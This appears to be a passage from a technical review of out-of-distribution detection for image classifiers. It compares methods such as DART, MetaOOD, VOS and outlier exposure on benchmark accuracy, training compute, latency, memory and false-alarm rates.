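Mistakes in sorting ID from OOD images matter much less in TALOR than they would in MOL. With a single correction for all images, AUROC was 82.4%. TALOR's own sorting raised it to 83.5%, and perfect sorting would have raised it to 86.3%. TALOR also improved on the unadapted model when 20% or 70% of the images were OOD. But if a stream shows only a few classes for a long time, as on the motorway, the average that TALOR subtracts could contain useful class information.

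DART, the method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, makes direct use of the OOD inputs in the stream. It keeps two running averages of features, one for images it judges ID and one for images it judges OOD. Softmax confidence provides the first division. After that, DART scores each image by its distances d_ID and d_OOD to the two averages:

1 − d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD)

An image at distance 6 from the ID average and 4 from the OOD average scores 0.4, where higher means more familiar. DART uses these scores to divide the batch again and update both averages, so the averages follow the weather as it changes. DART does this at several layers of the network and combines the scores, because blur and noise affect different layers. If the first division was badly wrong, the two averages can end up swapped. DART checks for this every ten batches by comparing them with a new division based on softmax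 confidence.

On damaged ImageNet pictures, DART averaged an AUROC of 89.1%, against 80.0% for ODIN, the best of the other methods. The test conditions were favourable to DART, because every batch contained 100 ID and 100 OOD images, and the OOD images usually came from one dataset. When all five OOD datasets appeared together, DART's AUROC fell to 68.1%. Its AUROC was 66.6% on ImageNet-O, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's in complexity but show other things.

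Batches with a very uneven mix of in-distribution and OOD images can also distort the averages. DART still worked when only 1% of the images were OOD, but it needed a special procedure to stabilise the averages at the start. A long run without any OOD images may be harder to handle, because the rule that divides each batch always produces two groups. DART also doesn't improve the classifier, which makes as many mistakes in fog as before.

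### MetaOOD: choosing a detector from past results

Some changes are too large for an existing detector to adapt to, such as a move from photographs of animals to pictures of clothing. A different detector may then work better. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-learning to choose a detector based on results from earlier datasets, instead of training a new one.

MetaOOD chooses among 11 existing detectors, including softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and nearest neighbours. Qin and colleagues first measured how well each detector worked on a set of known ID–OOD dataset pairs. They then used a language model to turn short descriptions of the datasets and detectors into vectors, and trained a model based on decision trees to predict AUROC from these vectors. For a new pair, MetaOOD selects the detector with the highest predicted AUROC, without running any of them.

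The choice matters because a score can work well with one ID dataset and poorly with another. In their measurements, Mahalanobis distance separated FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, from iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals with an AUROC of 99.6%. With ImageNet as the ID data, the same score reached only 61.2%. OpenMax, which models how far correctly classified inputs usually lie from the centre of their class, reached about 94% in both cases.

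Qin and colleagues compared MetaOOD with 11 other ways of choosing a detector on 24 test pairs, ranking each by the AUROC of the detector it selected. MetaOOD had the best average rank, 3.17. A version of MetaOOD that used image statistics instead of the written descriptions came second, at 4.38. Always using the detector with the best past average gave 4.48, as did asking GPT-4o mini, which picked OpenMax every time.

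A higher-ranked detector may have only a slightly better AUROC. With ImageNet as the ID data and the five large-scale OOD sets, OpenMax was always within three points of the best of the 11 detectors, so even perfect selection would have gained little. Selection mattered much more with FashionMNIST, where Mahalanobis distance beat OpenMax by about six to nine points.

Selecting a detector took seconds, and fitting it took roughly 20 to 85 seconds in four examples. Most of the work comes earlier, in running all the candidate detectors on labelled ID–OOD pairs.

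The test was also less independent than Qin and colleagues state. The same collection of textures is in both groups of OOD data, as "Texture" in one and "Textures" in the other, although they say that no dataset in the test pairs appeared during training. MetaOOD also needs descriptions of both the ID and OOD data, and a user may not be able to describe the OOD data before deployment. It always selects a detector, even when no past dataset resembles the new one. Qin and colleagues plan to let it answer "I do not know" in such cases.

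## Training compute and the detection it buys

According to Zhang and colleagues, very few papers on OOD detection consider how much time or memory the methods need. The first version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), ran 35 methods in one code base and recorded how long each took to train on CIFAR-100. Version 1.5 uses cleaner data and usually trains each method three times instead of once, so its detection results are more reliable.

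### Seconds on CIFAR-100

These are some of the results from the first version:

| Method | Time, seconds | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77 | 80.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85 | 79.9% | 82.2% | 77.1% |
| Energy | 92 | 71.3% | 68.0% | 77.1% |
| ConfBranch | 2,711 | 68.9% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| PixMix | 4,537 | 79.6% | 85.5% | 77.1% |
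| Outlier exposure | 8,122 | 63.7% | 71.0% | 51.4% |
| LogitNorm | 8,308 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| UDG | 10,110 | 75.8% | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 15,380 | 82.7% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| VOS | 34,453 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 77.1% |

The times cover training and testing, but those for the three post-hoc scores at the top leave out training the classifier. Softmax confidence also needs a trained classifier, so the listed times, in which outlier exposure takes 105 times as long, overstate the difference.

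ConfBranch's training time gives a rough idea of the missing figure for a plain classifier. ConfBranch trains an ordinary classifier with a small extra branch that estimates confidence, which took 2,711 seconds, or about 45 minutes. If a plain classifier takes nearly as long, outlier exposure takes about three times as long as a classifier with a post-hoc score, and VOS about 12 times as long. The factor of three would be consistent with using two outliers for every ID image in each training step, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

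The times are not precise. Scoring by the largest logit requires only slightly less arithmetic than softmax confidence, yet it took 57 seconds instead of 77. The discrepancy is more serious for LogitNorm, which only normalises the logits before computing the loss. That should add almost no time, but LogitNorm took three times as long as ConfBranch. Some of the large differences in the table may therefore come from the settings or the machines.

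### Hours on ImageNet-100

Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives approximate training times for ImageNet-100. This table combines them with the detection results that Liao and colleagues list for the same dataset:

| Method | Training, hours | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8.2 | 48.7% | 87.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.2 | 41.4% | 87.6% |
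| ReAct | 8.2 | 41.2% | 87.6% |
| VOS | 8.2 | 49.0% | 87.5% |
| NPOS | 8.4 | 44.0% | 85.4% |
| GAN outliers | 13.4 | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 26.8 | 38.8% | 87.5% |

Here the times for the post-hoc methods include training the classifier. Dream-OOD took 8.2 hours to align the image features with Stable Diffusion's text embeddings, 10.1 hours to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 hours to train the final classifier. In total, it took 18.6 hours longer than ReAct, and its FPR95 was 2.4 points lower. The generated images can be reused, so a second classifier for the same classes would need only the 8.5 hours of training.

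Liao and colleagues report a total time of 16.66 hours for Dream-OOD and 16.72 hours for BOOD, so BOOD takes almost no extra time to achieve its lower FPR95. BOOD also needs less storage. The generated images take up about 11.7 gigabytes with either method, but Dream-OOD stores another 2.9 gigabytes of outlier features, compared with 7 megabytes for BOOD.

Their total for Dream-OOD is about ten hours below Du's, mostly because they report 0.61 hours for the alignment step and Du reports 8.2. They may have timed that step on CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller. But they report 8.5 hours for the final training step, the same as Du's figure for ImageNet-100. If 0.61 hours is enough to train on CIFAR-100's 50,000 images, the final step should take roughly two hours on that dataset, even with 100,000 generated images of the same size added. Their rows may therefore describe different datasets.

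HamOS fine-tunes an already trained network. Li and Zhang report that its Markov chains need more computation than simple Gaussian sampling, but that its total time is comparable to VOS's and NPOS's, and lower than NPOS's on ImageNet-1K.

### Why the sources disagree about VOS

In the OpenOOD measurements, VOS took about 12 times as long to train as an ordinary classifier, but in Du's measurements it took no longer. The OpenOOD team's unfamiliarity with VOS is unlikely to explain the difference, because Du led the work on VOS and co-authored both versions of OpenOOD.

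Image size explains part of the difference. VOS draws 10,000 random vectors per class each time it synthesises outliers, or a million for 100 classes. Training steps on CIFAR's small images are so quick that this sampling can take longer than the rest of the step, but it would be a smaller share of the total on full-sized photographs.

But that affects only the ratio. On CIFAR-100, VOS took almost nine hours longer than ConfBranch. Du's figures show no extra time on ImageNet-100, which has the same number of classes and more than twice as many training images. The extra work should take at least as many hours there, unless the batches were much larger or synthesis ran for only a small part of training.

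The rest of the gap probably comes from the code, the hardware and the training schedule. Yang and colleagues used two RTX 3060 graphics cards, while Du and colleagues used RTX 2080 Tis. VOS adds no computation until synthesis begins, which in Du and colleagues' PASCAL experiments was two-thirds of the way through training. Neither source includes a controlled comparison of these factors.

Du's thesis also reports training times for object detection, which fall between the two extremes. An object detector with a post-hoc score took 9.7 hours to train on PASCAL and 27 hours on driving scenes. With VOS, training took 11.4 and 32.7 hours, or 18% and 21% longer. The extra time seems reasonable given that VOS lowered FPR95 by about nine points in the original PASCAL experiments, although those used a different detector.

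The computation VOS needs grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet-1K, it has to draw ten million vectors at a time. Zhang and colleagues left VOS and NPOS out of their ImageNet-1K results because they could not run them on the two 24-gigabyte graphics cards they used for this dataset. They also left out CSI, which trains a network to distinguish images from altered copies of themselves. They have no CSI results even for ImageNet-200, a smaller dataset they introduced partly to reduce the computation needed for large-scale experiments. Li and Zhang later fine-tuned VOS and NPOS on ImageNet-1K.

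### VOS and plain energy scoring

Version 1.5 of OpenOOD gives these AUROC values, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% | 82.50% | 90.86% |
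| VOS | 87.70% | 90.83% | 80.93% | 81.32% | 82.51% | 91.00% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | 88.30% | 81.41% | 84.84% | 89.02% |

On near-OOD data, VOS performs almost identically to the energy score on an ordinary classifier. The largest difference is 0.12 points, on CIFAR-10, where each method's results varied by nearly half a point between runs. Pseudo-outliers just outside the ID features ought to help most with near-OOD inputs, so this result is disappointing even if training takes as little time as Du reports.

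VOS seems to help a little with far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100. It beat the energy score by 1.6 points here, 3.1 points in Li and Zhang's tests and 2.4 points in the results Liao and colleagues list. On CIFAR-10, however, it was 0.4 points worse in both Zhang and colleagues' tests and Li and Zhang's. On ImageNet-100 it was about half a point better.

### Where collected outliers pay off

Outlier exposure had a much larger effect. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was eight points above softmax confidence and seven points above the best post-hoc score. That gain is well worth tripling the training time. On far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, however, outlier exposure was 1.1 points below softmax confidence and almost five points below the 93.9% reached by ASH, a post-hoc method that removes many of the feature values before scoring.

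Zhang and colleagues explain that outliers help mainly when they resemble the OOD inputs in the test. The outliers they use for CIFAR-100, called TIN-597, come from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but their photographs are similar. The far-OOD test sets, which contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenery, look quite different, and on them outlier exposure was no better than several methods that use no outliers.

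This explanation fits CIFAR-100 better than the other datasets. The same outliers raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC by 5.3 points on the same kinds of far-OOD images. For ImageNet-200, the near-OOD gain was only 1.5 points, even though the outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes and one near-OOD test set came from a larger version of ImageNet. A lack of resemblance can explain why outliers fail to help, but not why detection became worse than without them.

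The cleanliness of the outlier set mattered even more. In the first version of OpenOOD, outlier exposure used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes objects from CIFAR's own classes. Near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 63.7%, about 16 points below softmax confidence, and ID accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.4%. A later version used the cleaned TIN-597 set, and AUROC was 88.3% and accuracy 76.8%. Both versions trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, so they used a similar amount of compute, but outlier exposure had one of the worst results in the first and the best near-OOD result in the second. Other details may also have changed between the versions.

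UDG, which sorts a mixed pool into ID images and outliers, showed the opposite pattern. It was the best outlier method in the first version, where the pool was mixed. In version 1.5, its ID accuracy on ImageNet-200 was 68.1%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary classifier. The pool there contained no ID classes, so any ID label UDG gave its images was wrong, which may explain the lower accuracy.

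Most other training methods lowered ID accuracy by less than one point. Outlier exposure lowered it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 0.6 on ImageNet-200. VOS lowered it by at most 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and by 0.8 on CIFAR-10, though its accuracy there varied by 0.6 points between runs. These figures come from ordinary test images, so they don't measure accuracy under covariate shift, where Li and colleagues found a much larger loss.

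### Do the benchmarks undersell training?

Zhang and colleagues found that training methods did well on the small CIFAR datasets, while post-hoc methods led on ImageNet-1K. With an ordinarily trained classifier, ASH had the best AUROC on ImageNet-1K, at 78.2% on near-OOD data and 95.7% on far-OOD data. The best training methods reached 76.5% and 92.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods may need larger networks or longer training at this scale.

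Unequal tuning could also have favoured the post-hoc methods. Version 1.5 can automatically search for a post-hoc method's best settings, using a small set of OOD images kept out of the test. For training methods, Zhang and colleagues used each method's originally published settings whenever possible, because searching for better ones would have been slow. At the speeds measured in the first version, trying five settings would take about seven minutes for nearest neighbours, 11 hours for outlier exposure and two days for VOS.

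Poor settings can hurt post-hoc scores too. In the first version, the energy score had a near-OOD AUROC of only 71.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.0% for the largest logit. The two scores should nearly agree at a temperature of 1, because the largest logit dominates the sum in the energy formula. At a very high temperature, the energy depends on the average of the logits, which is much less informative, so a badly chosen temperature is one possible cause of the gap. In version 1.5, the energy score reached 80.9% and VOS rose from 71.9% to 80.9%, so whatever changed between the versions affected VOS far more than its pseudo-outliers did.

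Papers that introduce new methods often report larger gains, partly because they use other test sets. On ImageNet-100, NPOS lowered average FPR95 from 48.7% with the energy score to 44.0%. The separate results show where that gain came from:

| OOD test set | Energy, FPR95 | Nearest neighbours, FPR95 | NPOS, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 32.5% | 28.7% | 53.8% |
| Places (scenes) | 50.8% | 65.8% | 59.7% |
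| SUN (scenes) | 47.6% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Textures | 63.8% | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| Average | 48.7% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

NPOS was worse than the energy score on three of the four sets. Its whole advantage came from textures, which the nearest-neighbour score detects almost as well without retraining. Its results on CIFAR-100 were similarly uneven, with an FPR95 of 11.1% on house numbers but 79.1% on scenes, compared with 81.7% on scenes for softmax confidence.

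Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-200 results follow the same pattern. Among the methods tested without extra data augmentation, NPOS had the highest far-OOD AUROC, 94.5%. One of the three far-OOD sets is textures. On near-OOD data, NPOS reached only 79.4%, four points below softmax confidence. Method papers and benchmarks can therefore report different results for NPOS that are both correct, and whether to use it depends on which kind of OOD input matters more to the user.

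### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests confirm that training can help on small datasets. In Li and Zhang's far-OOD tests, HamOS had a lower FPR95 than the post-hoc nearest-neighbour score, by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on CIFAR-100. ID accuracy fell by about half a point in both cases. On near-OOD data, they report that HamOS beat every other method for CIFAR-10, but no method was clearly best for CIFAR-100.

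On ImageNet-1K, the choice of score seems to matter more than the pseudo-outliers. With nearest-neighbour distances, HamOS's pseudo-outliers lowered FPR95 by less than two points, to 44.6%. Li and Zhang report that HamOS reached 25.6% when they scored inputs with Scale, a post-hoc method that rescales the features. Switching scores doesn't require retraining, so the larger improvement also took less compute.

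Training on collected outliers still worked best for detecting near-OOD data on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 BootOOD experiments. It was weak at detecting far-OOD data on CIFAR-100, and AOE partly reduced that weakness in 2026 by using softer targets.

Post-hoc methods still have not solved detection at ImageNet scale. Even the best of them accepted most of the hard OOD inputs in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) as in-distribution.

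### Other uses for the same compute

Extra training time can go into a deep ensemble instead of outliers. A deep ensemble trains several ordinary networks and combines their predictions. In the first version of OpenOOD, it took less than half as long to train as VOS and had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, 82.7%. It also raised ID accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5%, whereas most methods designed for detection left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The disadvantage is that every network has to process every input.

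Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, adds no such overhead once the network is in use. PixMix, one such method, took 4,537 seconds to train and raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 85.5%, about eight points above softmax confidence, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its near-OOD AUROC of 93.1% was the highest of any method in the first version.

Augmentation also works at a larger scale and combines well with post-hoc scores. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier with AugMix augmentation and then applied ASH. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 78.2% with ASH alone to 82.2%, the best result of all their methods, and ID accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. They attribute the gains to varied training images, which discourage a network from relying on incidental patterns that OOD images may share. But StyleAugment, which changes the style of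 images, left near-OOD AUROC with ASH unchanged and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

A third option is to start from a network someone else trained on a very large collection. Zhang and colleagues took DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, and trained only a final classification layer for ImageNet-1K. The resulting classifier beat a fully trained one of the same architecture on ID accuracy and in every detection test. The user's own training takes little compute, but the original training took a lot, and DINOv2 may have learned from images similar to the OOD test data.

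### No meta-learning in the comparison

Neither version of OpenOOD includes a meta-learning method, so there are no comparable training times or detection results for OOD-MAML, MADOD or MOL.

Adding meta-learning methods to the existing tests would provide little useful evidence, because OpenOOD gives every method a fixed list of classes and plenty of examples, such as 500 training images for each CIFAR-100 class. Meta-learning is meant for new classes with perhaps five examples each, or for conditions that keep changing. A fair comparison would spread the compute used for meta-training over all the later tasks and count the time each method needs to adapt to a new one. An ordinary classifier would have to be retrained or fine-tuned for each task, so which approach uses less compute could depend on the number of tasks.

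## Latency, memory and false alarms in a running system

A classifier trains once but may score a million inputs a day. If a detector adds one millisecond to each input, it uses an extra 1,000 seconds of computing a day. Within six days, that exceeds the roughly 5,400 seconds that outlier exposure added to training on CIFAR-100. A method that takes longer to train can therefore use less computing time overall if it runs faster.

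### The work for each input

After outlier exposure, scoring an input takes only the classifier's usual forward pass and a quick calculation on the logits. The same is true of Wan and colleagues' AOE. VOS adds only the small network φ, whose single input is the energy.

Methods that generate images or text don't need the generator after training. Text detectors can still need a lot of compute to run, because the scoring model is large. Abbas and colleagues' detector sends every text through Llama-2 13B, which adds a full pass unless the same model also classifies the text.

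| Method | Work per input | Kept for scoring or updates |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, AOE | One forward pass | Nothing extra |
| VOS, Dream-OOD | One forward pass and φ | The small network φ |
| HamOS, CIDER | One forward pass and a search | Training features |
| OOD-MAML with N classes | N forward passes | N sets of weights |
| Meta OOD Learning | One forward pass between updates | Labelled training images |

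Early detection can save time when a model writes text. Hofmann and colleagues found that the encoder, the part of their summarisation model that reads the text, takes about 10% of the running time. AP-OOD needs only the encoder's output, so a flagged text can skip the much longer writing stage. Flagging 5% of texts would save about 4.5% of the total time, minus the time AP-OOD itself takes. But where OOD texts are rare, most of this saving comes from ordinary texts that are wrongly flagged and get no summary.

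### Storing and searching training features

A nearest-neighbour score needs this much memory for its stored training features:

memory = N × d × b

where N is the number of stored vectors, d is how many numbers each contains and b is the number of bytes per number. For ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50, this is 1.28 million × 2,048 × 4 bytes, or about 10.5 gigabytes. The network's own weights take up only about 0.1 gigabytes. *TriScore* (2026), which introduces a post-hoc detector, gives a range of 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes for four common networks, whose feature vectors differ in length.

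The search takes time as well as memory. Comparing one ImageNet picture with every stored vector requires 1.28 million × 2,048 multiplications, or about 2.6 billion, while running the ResNet-50 requires roughly 4 billion. Storing only a sample of the features reduces memory and search time proportionally, but may make detection less accurate.

Some distance-based scores avoid the search by summarising the features in advance. A Mahalanobis score for ImageNet-1K needs 1,000 class means and one shared covariance matrix, which together take about 25 megabytes. The training data is needed only once, to compute them.

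Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors that rely on stored features may be vulnerable to privacy attacks that extract information about the training data.

### Measured latency

Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50 and one 24-gigabyte graphics card. They measured the time from when the network received the pictures until the scores came out, and averaged five runs. Softmax confidence, the largest logit and ReAct added little or no time to the ordinary forward pass. ASH, nearest neighbours, CIDER and RotPred (a training method in which the network also learns to predict an image's rotation) increased the time by orders of magnitude.

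*TriScore* contains newer measurements, from October 2026. These are total times for a CIFAR-10 benchmark on one NVIDIA H100, a graphics card for data centres:

| Score | Time, seconds |
|---|---|
| Largest logit | 19.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 25.6 |
| Energy | 26.9 |
| ReAct | 37.8 |
| ODIN | 39.1 |
| ASH | 40.5 |
| TriScore | 65.4 |
| GEN | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 380.4 |

Nearest-neighbour detection took 15 times as long as softmax confidence, even with only 50,000 stored vectors from CIFAR-10. The gap would be wider with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

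ASH took only 1.6 times as long as softmax confidence here, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' result. Fixed work, such as loading images, may account for much of every total in the table and so hide part of the difference. The code also affects the timings. GEN, which computes a form of entropy from the logits, needs only one forward pass but took longer than TriScore, which needs three forward and three partial backward passes. Timing the actual implementation is therefore a better way to choose a fast detector than counting passes.

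### Small devices

Embedded hardware leaves much less room for extra computation. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compares methods for finding defective products in factories, where a camera may have to check several items a second. The tests used a Jetson, a small computer with a graphics processor, and a Raspberry Pi 5, which ran the methods on its CPU.

PatchCore, which compares parts of each image with stored features, took 119 milliseconds per image on the Jetson, or about eight images a second. DINOSaur took 91.6 milliseconds on the Jetson and 631 on the Raspberry Pi. UCAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model, took nearly a second on both devices. IUF needed more graphics memory than the Jetson has, and took 3.7 seconds per image on the Raspberry Pi.

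Other methods were faster but detected poorly. EfficientAD took only 34.7 milliseconds on the Jetson, but its detection performance fell sharply when it learned new tasks one after another. DNE was the fastest on the Raspberry Pi, but its AUROC was close to chance.

None of these methods uses outlier exposure, so the figures don't show what resources it would need on such devices. They suggest, though, that a score computed from existing logits has a large advantage on them. Training on the device is harder still, because methods that learn by gradient descent need far more memory than scoring does and hundreds of passes through the data for each new task.

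### Adapting during use

OOD-MAML computes three gradients for each class: one for the rough detector, one to move the fake images and one for the final detector. Five classes therefore take 15 gradient computations, which process only about 150 images in total if each class has five real images and five fakes. These computations need no second derivatives, because the outer loop runs only during meta-training.

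The larger share of the computation comes after adaptation, because Jeong and Kim run every input through all the adapted copies. Five classes need five forward passes per input, and a hundred classes need a hundred. The copies can't share any of this work because their weights differ. Iwata and Kumagai's density method scales much better, because it runs each input through one network and then evaluates one Gaussian per class.

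Meta OOD Learning needs one forward pass per input between updates, but each update repeats the inner loop of its training. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the system first recomputes every class mean and the shared covariance matrix from the labelled training images, because the adapter has changed their features. It then draws new pseudo-outliers and retrains the adapter and the classifier.

The feature extractor stays fixed, so a system could compute the extractor's outputs for the training images once and store them. This would save time on every update but use the amount of memory given by the formula above.

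Human work may matter more than computing time. If each update requires people to check 100 images and conditions change every hour, they would have to check 2,400 images a day.

### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags the other 5%, so 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs cause false alarms each day.

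If FPR95 is 40%, the detector also raises 600 true alarms. Cutting FPR95 to 10% raises the number of true alarms to 900 but leaves false alarms at 49,950, because the threshold still flags 5% of ID inputs. The share of alarms that are correct rises only from 1.2% to 1.8%. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 420 hours a day with either detector.

The general formula for the share of correct alarms, known as precision, is

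precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)a)

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, t is the share of OOD inputs flagged and a is the share of ID inputs flagged. On a test set that is half OOD, the detector with an FPR95 of 40% has a precision of 92%. The same detector has a precision of 1.2% in the example above.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes this point about detectors in general: t and a carry over to a new setting, but precision doesn't. In OOD detection, t and a may not carry over either, because t depends on which OOD inputs turn up and a can change with conditions such as the weather.

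Which detector is better can also depend on how rare its targets are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that has 9.4 times the false-positive rate. When 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms are correct, versus 13% of the ensemble's.

In a fast stream, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes an attack detector for industrial networks. In one test, the detector wrongly flagged 0.61% of normal traffic. At the 340 decisions a second measured on its test network, this rate would produce about two false alarms a second, or nearly 180,000 a day.

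### Choosing a stricter threshold

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a more OOD-like score before the detector raises an alarm. This also loses true alarms, and FPR95 alone doesn't determine how many. The following table assumes that ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width:

| ID inputs accepted | False alarms per day | True alarms, FPR95 of 40% | True alarms, FPR95 of 10% |
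|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,950 | 600 | 900 |
| 99% | 9,990 | 334 | 726 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 117 | 435 |

With the strictest threshold, 30% of the better detector's alarms are correct, but it misses more than half of the OOD inputs.

The table also shows that a lower FPR95 helps more than the comparison at 95% suggests. If 600 true alarms a day are enough, the better detector can use a stricter threshold and raise only about 3,750 false alarms instead of 49,950. Real scores may have longer tails than bell curves, so an operator would need to measure this reduction on real data.

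Some operators may instead need to catch a fixed share of OOD inputs, however many false alarms that causes. *TriScore*, like Zhang and colleagues, treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the best of 16 detectors flagged 9.5% of ID images when the OOD images were plants and animals from iNaturalist. When the OOD images came from NINCO, a hand-picked near-OOD set, the best detector flagged 49.2% of ID images. In the example above, catching 950 of the 1,000 OOD inputs would cause about 95,000 false alarms a day at the iNaturalist rate and 491,000 at the NINCO rate.

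Setting a strict threshold takes many ID examples. Of 5,000 held-out ID images, only five fall beyond a threshold that accepts 99.9%. Meta OOD Learning receives 100 images per update, so even a threshold that accepts 95% leaves only about five beyond it. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7% instead of 5%. At about a million ID inputs a day, that is the difference between about 30,000 and 70,000 false alarms. Using the same 100 images for adaptation could also bias the threshold.

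In systems that act over time, a strict threshold can also delay the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for reinforcement-learning agents. One detector raised an alarm only when a score rose above the highest value seen on held-out ID data. Many abnormal scores exceeded the normal scores at the same moment but stayed below this threshold until late in the run.

### When a detector needs new outliers or training

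Adding a class can turn former outliers into ID data. Suppose a classifier of cars and trucks also has to recognise buses. If its outlier set contains buses, training has made it unconfident about them, so someone has to remove those pictures and retrain it with labelled buses. Pseudo-outliers need replacing too, because a point between two old classes may lie inside the new one. Generated pictures and texts have to be checked for examples of the new class. OOD-MAML needs only five pictures of buses and three gradient computations to add the class, but every later input takes one more forward pass.

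A classifier that learns new classes in stages can forget the old ones, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) notes that this forgetting directly harms the detector's performance. An operator therefore has to test the detector on both old and new classes after each stage.

A replacement base model can train on the same collected outliers, generated pictures and generated texts, because these are ordinary files. Stored features, feature-space pseudo-outliers and thresholds are specific to one network, so they have to be rebuilt for the new one. A meta-learned detector has to go through meta-training again.

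Post-hoc scores need no retraining when the network changes, but they may stop working well, so the operator may have to switch to a different score. In *TriScore*'s tests on ImageNet, the Scale score had an average AUROC of 88.9% with a ResNet-50 and 67.0% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

Drift, a gradual change in the inputs, can affect both false and true alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that many detectors tend to flag ID images whose appearance has changed. If fog raised the share of flagged ID inputs from 5% to 20%, the example system would raise 199,800 false alarms a day instead of 49,950. Resetting the threshold on foggy ID images would bring that number back down but might not restore detection of OOD inputs. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, severe image damage raised the energy score's FPR95 with a ResNet-50 from 38.2% to 86.7%, even with the threshold reset for each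 batch. At those rates, the 1,000 daily OOD inputs would produce 133 true alarms instead of 618.

If resetting the threshold isn't enough, the classifier needs training images from the new conditions, and the outliers should come from those conditions too. Otherwise, the network could learn that foggy images are ID and clear ones are OOD, whatever they show.

Automatic drift monitors can trigger this work, but they also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested such monitors over 30 days. The population stability index, which compares how often values fall into each of several ranges, raised false alarms on nearly every day when batches had fewer than 200 examples. A system that retrained at each alarm would therefore retrain almost daily without needing to. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, had the best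 balance of false alarms and sensitivity at a batch size of 200. Correcting for repeated testing reduced false alarms further but made the monitors less sensitive to real drift.

New kinds of OOD input are harder to notice, because the detector may accept them. In the example with an FPR95 of 10%, the system accepts 949,150 inputs a day, and only 100 of them are OOD. A reviewer who checked 1,000 accepted inputs at random would usually find none of those 100. Complaints and records of later failures are probably better places to look for new outliers.

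Flagged inputs are easier to collect, but they need review before anyone trains on them. At the 95% threshold, 98% of the example system's alarms are in-distribution inputs. Outlier exposure on the unreviewed alarms would mostly train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on inputs from its own classes.
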